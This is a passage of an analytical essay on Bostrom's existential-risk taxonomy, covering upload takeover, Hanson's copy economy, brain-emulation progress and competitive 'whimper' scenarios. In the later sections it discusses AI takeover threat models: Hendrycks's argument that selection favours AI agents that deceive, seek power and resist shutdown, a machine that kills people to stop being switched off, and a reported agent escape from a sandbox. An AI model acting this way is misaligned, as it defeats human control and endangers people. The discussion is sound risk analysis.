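The claim gets weaker as the upload modifies itself. Bostrom mentions enhancing an upload by running it faster, giving it more computing resources, or streamlining its architecture. Running it faster leaves the mind unchanged, but streamlining could remove things that mattered. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that small changes can alter a person. Common antidepressants affect emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino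 acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Making somebody vastly more intelligent would be a far larger intervention.

A careful upload could test each change to itself on a copy first. But the version that approved the hundredth change would already have been altered by the previous ninety-nine, and might approve of things the original person would have found appalling. Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its top goal is less reassuring here, because humans often have no definite top goal.

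If the upload lost consciousness or kept no recognisable trace of its old values, its human origin would no longer be a good reason to count it as a survivor. It would then belong with superintelligences that have faulty goals, and its takeover would be a bang if it killed everyone and usually a shriek if it did not. It therefore makes more sense to classify the scenario by the mind that ends up in control than by the person who was uploaded.

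### What a thousandfold speed-up would do

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would do about 2.7 years of thinking in a day and about 19 years in a week, long enough to master several professions. It would still be the same person, however. Speed gives the upload more time to look for ways to improve itself but does not guarantee that it will find any.

The rest of the world would not speed up with the upload. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, and at this speed one month would feel like 82 years. A computer calculation that takes a minute would feel like nearly 17 hours. Hanson noticed that computers seem slower to a fast upload, and that the Earth seems bigger because messages take subjectively longer to cross it. For physical work, he proposed a smaller body. He calculated that, with computers built by advanced nanotechnology, a human-shaped body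 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than ours and hold a brain that kept up with it.

Bostrom writes that an upload could "rapidly invent new technologies or perfect nanotechnological designs". This is more plausible for mathematics and software, where most of the work is thinking, than for a machine that people must build and test to learn whether the design is right. An upload could plan its experiments better and run many at once, but it could not make cells grow or concrete set a thousand times faster.

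The first upload would probably be much slower than this. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, early emulations on current kinds of hardware might reach about five times human speed. All the chips have to synchronise for every tenth of a millisecond of the brain's time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. The post also describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on 14,000 processors at about 1/120 of real time. Specially designed hardware could be much faster, but if people had to develop it after the first uploads appeared, the takeover would be less sudden and others would have time to respond.

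### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson, like Bostrom, supposes that uploads come before human-level AI, but he describes a very different world. He thinks the most important fact about uploads is that people can copy them.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who decides that a copy of her would have a life worth living if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. As long as lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the money for its own hardware, repay the loan and still be glad to exist. So she makes copies, and the copies make copies, until wages fall to the lowest she will accept. Most uploads may refuse to copy themselves this way, but a few willing ones are enough to bring down wages for the whole profession unless somebody stops them, and a large share of contract lawyers may then be copies of one woman.

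Hanson expected wages to fall far, perhaps to subsistence, as the uploads most willing to work for little pay multiplied. He did not think this would be a catastrophe, let alone an existential one. Total wealth would grow, and ordinary people who owned the right assets could stop working and still get richer, while the many poor uploads would mostly be glad to be alive. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax copying rather than ban it, and to compensate the losers. The risk that competition would go on to destroy what people value belongs under whimpers.

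He also thought uploads were unlikely to take over by force. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because they could not be sure which group would be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. This is sensible advice for groups of roughly equal ability that depend on one another, but it has little bearing on entry 6.1, where the upload has surpassed everyone and no longer needs them.

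Hanson and Bostrom disagree mainly over how easily people could improve a mind once they had copied it. Hanson assumes that uploading requires little understanding of the brain's overall organisation, so uploads stay "basically the same sort of people" on the inside. He says the upload era ends when people learn enough to modify minds substantially. Bostrom assumes that uploading itself makes enhancement much easier. Software is easier to experiment on than a living brain, which favours Bostrom, but being able to try many changes does not guarantee a runaway process.

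The uploads in Hanson's future could also be less diverse than one would expect from their huge number. If hardware is cheap and fast when uploading begins, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every job, though no single mind would rule. He thought that delaying uploading would make the lack of diversity worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and give the first uploads a bigger advantage.

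### Groups of copies that act as one

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a possibility between Bostrom's single ruler and Hanson's crowded market. His superorganism is a group of related uploads that behaves politically like a single mind and whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Such a group would be extremely productive. It could save an upload's state when she was rested and at her best, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. A member of a superorganism would accept this treatment, which a selfish upload would try to escape. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives the destruction of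 their body if an identical copy appears elsewhere. Someone with such a view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

The political advantage comes from loyalty. Copies of one carefully tested upload start with the same motives, and the group can replace them before experience changes those motives. It could staff an entire army, police force and civil service with them, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would be horrified by that death toll, but a superorganism that could soon replace its dead might consider the war worth starting.

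These groups would make it easier to form a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. Shulman concludes that they increase the risk of rule by uploads with objectionable values but reduce the risk from unrestrained competition. The same methods could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

His argument doesn't require two of the conditions in entry 6.1, superintelligence and runaway enhancement. Given enough hardware, copies of one ordinary uploaded person with the right temperament could staff a world government. Such a takeover would be a shriek if the copies ran a narrow posthuman world, or a crunch if they froze development before humanity became posthuman.

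The method's weak point is the regular replacement of copies. A government has to respond to new events, and a copy that learns from them may come to see its orders differently. Shulman allows the group to save new versions that have learned something useful, but each one brings back some of the risk of drift that deletion was supposed to remove. The method looks more dependable for guards and inspectors than for policymakers.

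### Where brain emulation stands

Shulman took the 2008 roadmap's estimates to suggest that emulating a human brain might be feasible by the middle of this century. Since then, researchers have made far more progress in mapping brains than in emulating them. The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | What researchers have mapped | What their models do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | About ten complete nervous systems | Reproduce basic movement |
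| Adult fruit fly (about 140,000 neurons in the brain) | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | Predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse (about 70 million neurons) | One cubic millimetre of cortex, still mostly uncorrected | Represent pieces of cortex, with many connections inferred |
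| Human (about 86 billion neurons) | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Test whether hardware can handle simplified neurons at this scale |

The map of the male fly is the most recent of these. Berg, Beckett and colleagues released it in a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and the journal version followed in September 2026. It covers more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes it as a challenge to the idea that control of behaviour is centralised. If control is not centralised, scanning the brain alone may leave out part of what an upload needs.

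In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The brain model, which Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024, takes its connections from a map of a female fly's brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the model were measured and which were assumed. The map supplies the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. Another program predicts which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron gets the same firing threshold because nobody can measure it for each cell. When the modellers switch on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested predictions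 like this on living flies, with mixed results.

The body is further from being an upload. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a handful of signals from the brain model steer controllers that imitate the movements of real flies. The company slightly modified the walking controllers from an existing virtual body, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The visual input is "somewhat 'decorative'" and has little influence on behaviour, while learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The feeding and grooming circuits are evidence that wiring explains some behaviour. But the fly's leg movement is a simulation in the sense of the 2008 roadmap, because it matches the behaviour without reproducing its causes.

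The lack of learning is the most serious gap for entry 6.1. The best worm and fly models keep the strengths of their connections fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a human upload with fixed connections might think plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no lasting memories. It could hardly redesign itself, because it would forget what it had just discovered. To add learning, researchers would need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy it.

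Cost is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. AI could take over the correction, which accounts for most of the expense.

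The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (2026) describes a review that found measurement, more than computing power, to be the main barrier. The review is about a digital twin that keeps changing along with a living person. The scenario in entry 6.1 would need only one destructive scan, but that scan would have to capture everything that matters the first time.

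### If capable AI comes first

AI can now do much of the intellectual work that humans do, but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that human uploads will come after AI with general human ability, probably by at least a year. A very capable AI could trace neurons and design experiments at almost no cost, but it would still have to wait for tissue to absorb chemicals and for cultured neurons to mature. A cautious team would also want to succeed with mice before destroying a human brain.

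The first upload would then arrive after advanced AI and be expensive to run. The post roughly estimates that thinking at one to five times human speed would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. The post notes that compressing the emulation into a smaller network might reduce the cost by an unknown amount. But AI systems would also be improving, without having to preserve a particular person, so the upload would have no obvious way to get far ahead of everyone else.

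Hanson's economy fails for the same reason. He says having loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, so there would be hardly any point in working. Employers would not need to borrow money to copy a lawyer if a cheaper AI could draft the contract.

A person who controlled a superintelligence could still use it to become an upload and rule the world. But the power would come from the AI, so the case fits better under entry 6.3, where a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence. Uploading would mainly affect how long the ruler lived.

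Entry 6.1 could become relevant again if governments stopped the development of advanced AI but allowed work on brain emulation to continue. The post puts the chance that such a moratorium holds and uploads are useful at about 1 per cent. Some people favour uploading in that situation because they trust humans more than machines. They would have to decide whom to upload first and how to stop that person from preventing everyone else from being uploaded.

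## Placing competition among uploads and machines

In entry 7.1, the first of Bostrom's whimpers, many uploads and machines compete for resources, and those that spend nothing on art, friendship or even consciousness grow slightly faster than the rest. This could happen without a faulty superintelligence, a selfish ruler or anyone wanting the result. Bostrom thought this scenario more complicated than almost any other in the 2002 paper. He outlined the reasoning in eleven steps in an appendix, which he called a "suggestive narrative" and not a proof.

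### The eleven links

The links fall into four steps:

1. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly (links 1 to 4). Humans are still evolving, but too slowly for anyone to notice, because each generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and machine intelligences would have no such delay if they had the hardware. They could also predict which traits were about to lose out and change themselves in advance.
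2. The activities we value may not pay (link 5). Bostrom calls agents that spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists". In later work he calls them eudaemonic agents, meaning agents that are conscious and do some things for their own sake.
3. Agents that keep these activities lose ground (links 6 to 8). They grow more slowly than agents that put everything into growth, and unless someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, they may die out.
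4. Only coordination at the highest level can change which traits succeed (links 9 to 11). A society could tax the non-hobbyists, but it would then fall behind any society that did not. The tax is safe only under a singleton.

Evolution started with simple replicators and produced music and philosophy, but Bostrom argues in the first link that this record is no reason for confidence about the future. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent observers have anyone to look back on its record, so we would see a history of success whether such success was common or extremely rare. This is not evidence that things will get worse.

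Link 5 is the most important. Bostrom's example is play, which presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors and which we now value for itself. We might not value the behaviour that is useful in a posthuman economy, and it might not even involve consciousness. Neither outcome is certain, so the conclusion in link 11 is rightly conditional. A whimper may follow if no singleton forms and future conditions do not favour the activities we value.

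The scenario is a whimper because a worthwhile posthuman civilization exists before competition erodes it. If agents interested only in growth had dominated the posthuman world from the start, the same outcome would count as a shriek under the fourth sorting question.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two futures in which competition has this effect. He circulated a draft in May 2001, so the scenarios are as old as the taxonomy.

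In the first, uploads make many copies of themselves, and researchers learn to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Uploads then start to rent abilities they used to have. One upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialist module does it more cheaply, then hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and finally lets an executive module run its life. An upload that insists on doing these things itself, out of sentiment, gradually loses out to competitors that hire modules.

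The result could be a rich and very complex society in which nothing is conscious. We do not usually think that a corporation is conscious over and above the people who work for it, or that a piece of code is conscious at all. A world of vast networks and small modules might have no conscious beings at any level in between. Bostrom worries that machines with no welfare of their own might replace biological humans, but he does not object to replacement by machines as such.

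The weakest assumption here is that minds can easily be split into separate modules. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, and the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to count on it, since our minds evolved under limits that would no longer apply, such as slow neurons and the inability to copy skills. Economists argue that companies employ people, rather than buying each task on the market, partly because contracts are expensive to make and enforce. If connecting rented modules is also expensive, whole minds may survive for the same reason.

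If uploads can cheaply rent mental abilities to replace their own, the loss of the person would be hard to stop because no single step looks serious. An upload that gives up arithmetic has hardly changed. The same may seem true of each of the next hundred rentals, all of which make it richer, and lawmakers would have no obvious point at which to declare the person gone.

In the second scenario, workers are still conscious but no longer enjoy anything. The fittest do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This future would be less bleak if somebody designed workers who loved their jobs, though it would still lack most of what people now live for. Even the capacity for enjoyment might disappear if maintaining it took slightly more resources, since small inefficiencies matter over enough rounds of copying.

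The two scenarios match the two halves of the definition of a whimper, in which what we value either disappears completely or survives "to only a minuscule degree". Bostrom deliberately chose cases in which life keeps becoming more complex. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares them with an experiment in which it became simpler. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, because shorter strands copied faster and no longer needed the rest. The experiment illustrates well how quickly selection can discard what an environment stops rewarding. But posthuman agents, unlike RNA, might see what is coming and agree to stop.

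### A falling share and extinction

An agent can be "outcompeted" in two senses. Its share of total wealth may shrink while its own wealth holds steady or grows, or it may lose what it has and die out. With nearly perfect property rights, only the first can happen, because faster-growing rivals cannot take what eudaemonic agents already own. In 2002 Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce such rights over cosmic distances.

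Bostrom was also unsure whether a fall in eudaemonic agents' share would be enough for a whimper, and said it depended on how much potential was lost. By 2004 he called such a fall a disaster, since the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. But in the same paper he said unconscious property-owning robots might do more good than harm if they made the total large enough. It is therefore better to compare what eudaemonic agents end up with to what they could have had, and their share is only a rough guide to that.

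A simple calculation shows how fast a share can fall. Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent of all resources and grow by 4 per cent a year, while rivals start with 1 per cent and grow by 5. The ratio between the two groups has to go from 99:1 to 1:99, so it must fall by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. Each year it falls by a factor of 1.05/1.04. The time needed is

ln(9,801) / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 960 years.

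If the eudaemonic group doubles every 11 days and its rivals every 10, the ratio of its size to theirs halves every 110 days, since 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110. Falling by a factor of 9,801 takes about 13.3 halvings, or 1,458 days (about four years).

| | Growth of 4% against 5% a year | Doubling in 11 against 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals rise from 1% to 10% | About 250 years | About 1 year |
| Rivals rise from 1% to 99% | About 960 years | About 4 years |
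| Times the rivals double before reaching 99% | About 68 | About 146 |

These rates are invented, but Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days or less. The rivals in the right-hand column have a smaller proportional advantage and need more than twice as many doublings to take over. They still finish 240 times sooner because each doubling is so short.

This makes the word "gradually" in the definition of a whimper ambiguous. In the slow case, the eudaemonic group would be fifty times richer after a century and would still own 97 per cent of everything, so people might reasonably not worry. In the fast case, the whole change would happen within one American presidential term, which would be gradual in generations of uploads but sudden to a human observer. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that this kind of whimper might take relatively long, but in the later paper he says that with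 uploads the long run "may actually be quite short".

The four-year figure should not be used as a forecast, because 146 doublings would multiply a quantity by about 10⁴⁴, and nothing could grow that much in four years. Bostrom points out that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time. A population of uploads that copied themselves freely would soon outgrow its economy, and average income would fall towards subsistence, as in Hanson's upload economy.

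It also matters whether minds or wealth are doubling. If property rights hold, an upload that makes a million copies of itself gains no resources and only splits its savings among them. The copies could still win resources by working for very low wages, by outvoting everyone else, or by force. Very fast copying is therefore most dangerous where hardware is cheap or where numbers bring political power.

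### Why a market might not protect what people value

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could simply pay for what they value. Someone who thinks they could might point out that people today go on holiday without a subsidy, and that a free market might find a sensible balance between enjoying wealth and investing it.

Nobody enforces property rights perfectly, so powerful rivals could rob eudaemonic agents through a coup, many small thefts, or lobbying for unfair laws. Each side could rob the other, but the less productive side would probably lose more. Most of the universe also has no property rights yet, so whoever gets there first may take it.

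Values may also change. Eudaemonic agents might lose their original interests or create offspring who don't share them. Unless at least as many agents changed in the opposite direction, the eudaemonic population would shrink even if nobody stole from it.

There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want conscious, happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference. They all spend their money on something else, and such beings disappear.

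A patient agent that values enjoyment could avoid much of the competitive disadvantage by investing everything now and enjoying the proceeds later, once no good investments remained. It would then grow as fast as its rivals for as long as growth mattered. This is a serious objection to the idea that valuing enjoyment must put an agent at a disadvantage. But the plan fails if the agent's values drift over ages of investing, so that it no longer wants to enjoy itself, or if weak property rights let others take its savings.

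### Ways to survive without a world authority

The activities we value might remain useful as displays. Animals and people often show off in ways that are hard to fake, such as growing an enormous tail or giving expensive parties, which can attract mates and allies. Perhaps future minds will write poetry for the same reason. Bostrom is sceptical because many such displays are connected with sexual selection, and uploads can reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Some displays are not worth preserving anyway, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

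These are good reasons not to rely on display, but they do not show that consciousness wastes resources. Competition will not remove consciousness if intelligent behaviour requires it or if it uses no extra resources. Bostrom can accept this, because he argues only that we do not know.

Exact copying is another possible protection, since evolution needs variation. Error-correcting codes could reduce copying mistakes to almost nothing, and an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. But Bostrom points out that new variants would also come from learning, enhancement, and unexpected interactions between modules. He suggests that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change the original would not have approved. That might protect one careful upload, but it would not stop others who are happy to change. Some people alive today would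 surely give up leisure and copy themselves as often as possible if they could. The calculation above therefore starts with rivals at 1 per cent, and exact copying would preserve their preferences too.

A third possibility is that eudaemonic agents form alliances. Unlike competing plants, future agents could bargain, and they might be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, that they will never betray an ally. In a war over resources, rival coalitions would want the support of uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents would join the winning side in return for permanent protection, even though most of their allies did not share their way of life.

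This is the best objection to the claim that less efficient agents must eventually die out. It works only if nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone and the eudaemonic agents have something to offer before they become too weak. Many of them would also back the losing side. Bostrom adds that an alliance able to guarantee its members' safety forever would be a kind of singleton, so it would be better to create a singleton without fighting the war first.

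If defence were much easier than attack, small groups might not need allies. A group that nobody could conquer would be free to live as inefficiently as it liked. It would avoid extinction, but its share of the universe would fall as others claimed the rest.

### The singleton remedy and the shrieks

A single country could not solve the problem by taxing outsourcing, because its economy would grow more slowly than its neighbours'. Selection would then act on countries instead of minds. A government that saw this coming might drop the tax before its economy fell behind, so the effects of competition could appear almost at once. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading toward a terrible outcome, only a singleton could safely change its direction, because it has no outside competitors.

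He prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it was most productive and could still be high enough to keep eudaemonic minds competitive. The singleton would not have to eliminate every other type of agent, since most might be harmless and many useful. It could be a conventional world government, but it could also be a very powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading states, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It could give every space colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and could delay colonization until it knew how to do this reliably.

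However, a singleton also makes some of Bostrom's other disasters possible. To control evolution for millions of years, it would have to ensure that no movement inside it could ever overturn its constitution. A repressive regime that could do this would also be permanent, as in the shriek of entry 6.3 or the crunch of entry 5.2. Bostrom acknowledges this at the end of the 2004 paper, writing that a singleton may increase the risk that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent".

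Good intentions would not entirely remove the danger. To tax one kind of mind and subsidize another, officials would have to decide which minds are conscious and which activities are worth having. If they decided that some conscious minds were only tools, or that there was only one good way to live, the system could work as designed and still produce a shriek. They would also need the power to inspect the software of every mind that might be breaking the rules, which would be very useful to a tyrant.

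Leaving aside partial successes, creating a singleton reduces existential risk only if it is less likely to go permanently wrong than unrestrained competition. Nobody has good estimates of either probability. Waiting for more evidence would be sensible if competition were slow. At the growth rates in the left-hand column of the table, the share of resources held by people's rivals would take about 250 years to rise from 1 to 10 per cent. At the rates in the right-hand column, it would take about a year, which is hardly enough time to negotiate an ordinary treaty. In 2002 Bostrom warned that the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun. But in 2004 he said that even if a singleton was the only cure in the end, which policies to promote now was a separate question.

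Sotala doubts that any singleton will work and expects humanity to vanish eventually. That is more pessimistic than Bostrom's argument justifies, because Bostrom does not claim that harmful evolution is the default.

### Hanson's colonization race

Entry 7.1 also refers to a model of how competition in space might work. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no signs of alien civilizations. He imagines colonists travelling in "seeds" between "oases", which are stars or other places with useful resources. A seed lands, builds a colony, and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

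Colonists may begin with many different values, and some may want to settle down and enjoy a place. But those who settle will not stay at the front of the wave of colonization. After enough time, the colonists at the front will be descended from those who did whatever kept them there.

Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey on average. Each colony at the front then founds *N*/*A* new ones. Hanson shows that this number must be exactly 1 at a stable front. If it were larger, some colonists could launch earlier or fly farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead to form a new front. Competition therefore makes colonies at the front use any surplus to advance faster, and each only just replaces itself, however rich the oases are.

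The result implies enormous waste. Suppose a colony launches a trillion seeds so that one will survive. If seeds are equally likely to be destroyed in every stretch of space, making them twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed to a million, the square root of a trillion. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each of the better seeds, all to get a single seed to the next oasis.

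Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Bostrom's summary, in which selection favours replicators that spend everything on further probes, describes the front of the wave well. But in Hanson's model the wave leaves behind large amounts of matter and starlight that cannot support fast growth, and a slower civilization with different values might use them later. Hanson says he has not properly analysed such slower waves. Whether the race was a whimper or only a very wasteful start would depend on how much value they could recover.

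His argument also depends on the assumption that nobody owns an empty oasis. With enough coordination before the colonists left, the race might never start. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton should control its colonists before it sends them out, since it could hardly catch up with colonists already travelling near the speed of light.

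### Competition between AI systems

Twenty years after Bostrom's taxonomy, it was AI companies and not uploads that made the argument seem urgent. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety restated it for AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies will use many AI agents with different goals and abilities.
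- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so this can happen even when they train a new system from scratch.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Customers choose the agents that work best, and competitors copy them.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Repeated often enough, this process favours agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He expects many generations of AI to fit into a few minutes eventually, and he says the number of generations matters, not the time they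 take.

Hendrycks's argument is harder to classify than Bostrom's. In entry 7.1, a posthuman civilization loses what made it worthwhile, but in Hendrycks's story, ordinary humans lose control of their future, possibly before any of them become posthuman. This is a whimper only if we count the AIs as a posthuman civilization that began well. Otherwise, it is a crunch if humans survive but never develop further, and it fits none of Bostrom's definitions if they slowly die out. The same problem arises with gradual disempowerment, a later name for the slow loss of human influence to AI.

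The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to satisfy to support such a frightening conclusion. Dog breeding satisfies them too, and it has produced many gentle, obedient animals because breeders did not let aggressive ones reproduce. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. An AI that hides its selfishness from its makers could escape their selection, but Boudry and Friederich point out that it would have to be selfish already. Natural selection could explain this only if the selfishness built up over many generations without the makers noticing and acting.

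Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army might breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human control. So they disagree with him mainly about whether market competition resembles selective breeding or natural selection in the wild. Companies choose their products deliberately, which favours Boudry and Friederich. But a breeder who has to outsell other breeders cannot choose traits freely, and customers may not be able to tell an honest agent from a deceptive one that never gets caught.

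Their reply works less well against Bostrom's original scenario, which does not depend on selfish machines or blind selection. The uploads in that scenario outsource their minds knowingly. The modules they rent could all be obedient, and so domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and there could still be nobody left at the end. Foresight does not help unless agents can also coordinate, because an agent that foresees losing the competition has a reason to give up its hobbies sooner.

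The debate resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The paper's abstract, which also appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, mentions systems that already use evolutionary methods to search for better prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. The researchers want controls on replication, and selection pressures that disadvantage deceptive systems. The second proposal resembles Bostrom's idea of changing which traits succeed, but they present it as a matter for regulation and not as a reason to create a singleton.

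In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry's critical commentary by arguing that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is irreversible. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, but they disagree about how close it is. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, maintains that people have always kept AI fully domesticated and that language models have no drives of their own. He still supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, which is only mildly comforting, since an AI that did not depend on humans would not be a parasite.

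A commenter on Boudry's essay objected that an agent system running on OpenAI models had already broken out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If so, keeping AI domesticated is harder than the comparison with dogs suggests. But such an escape would lead to evolution only if the agents made copies that varied and the more successful copies kept copying themselves outside anyone's control.

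Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a system gets close to that point. They accept the trio's distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control selection, and open "ecosystem" settings, but say it will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. An obvious measure would be how fast a system can copy itself without human approval. If copying takes days, a regulator that reports once a year could miss most of the change.

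## Checking what the placements assume about who acts

Nobody in entry 7.1 wants what happens, while the upload in entry 6.1 gets exactly the world it wants. Bostrom sorted his scenarios by how they end, so this difference plays no part in the four categories. But anyone hoping to prevent the scenarios needs to know about it, because stopping a selfish ruler is a very different job from restraining a market. Three questions bring the difference out:

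1. Is there one agent, or are there many?
2. Who set the agent's goals?
3. Does anyone aim at the outcome?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, similarly sort large-scale harms from AI by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. These questions are mostly about the people who create the technology. For Bostrom's entries, it helps to ask about the machines too, because their makers have often lost control by the time the disaster happens.

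| Entry | Who acts | Where the goals come from | Who aims at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 and 6.2: superintelligence with faulty goals | One machine | Its makers, by mistake | No human; the machine aims at its goal, whatever that does to people |
| 6.1: transcending upload | One uploaded mind | Its own life as a person | The upload |
| 6.3: regime that controls the first superintelligence | A small group, with the machine as its instrument | The group | The group, though it may think the result is good |
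| 7.1: evolution | Very many uploads and machines | Many sources, with competition deciding which goals spread | Nobody |

In every row but the last, a single power decides what happens to the world. Critch and Russell complain that most research on existential risk from AI had focused on a single misaligned system. Russell had modelled humanity and its machines as one human facing one machine, and he and Critch now argue that this model is not enough. Their example of harm with no culprit is the 2010 "flash crash". Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Bostrom deserves some credit, because his first whimper has no culprit either.

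### Accident or deliberate act

Bostrom allows a bang to come from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". The disaster in entry 4.4 is both, because the machine's makers only wanted an answer to a mathematical problem, but the machine takes the solar system apart on purpose. It may not care whether anyone dies, although if it killed people to stop them from switching it off, it would be killing them as a means to its goal.

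This ambiguity affects the remedy but not the placement, since an accident and a deliberate act both qualify as bangs. If the problem is the makers' mistake, better engineering might prevent it. Once the machine is acting on purpose, however, people face an opponent that can respond to whatever they try.

Bostrom knew that accident and deliberate misuse could overlap, but he discussed this only for nanotechnology, in entry 4.6. He thought engineers could in principle make a fatal accident extremely unlikely, but military programmes might not let them. A state might even deliberately make its own weapons riskier to strengthen its threats. Similarly, an AI developer could skip safety tests to stay ahead of a rival, knowingly risking a disaster it did not intend.

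Nanotechnology also has separate entries among the bangs for malicious use and for accidents, while the only entry for superintelligence is for an accident. Someone who built a superintelligence to kill everyone would cause a bang that has no entry of its own.

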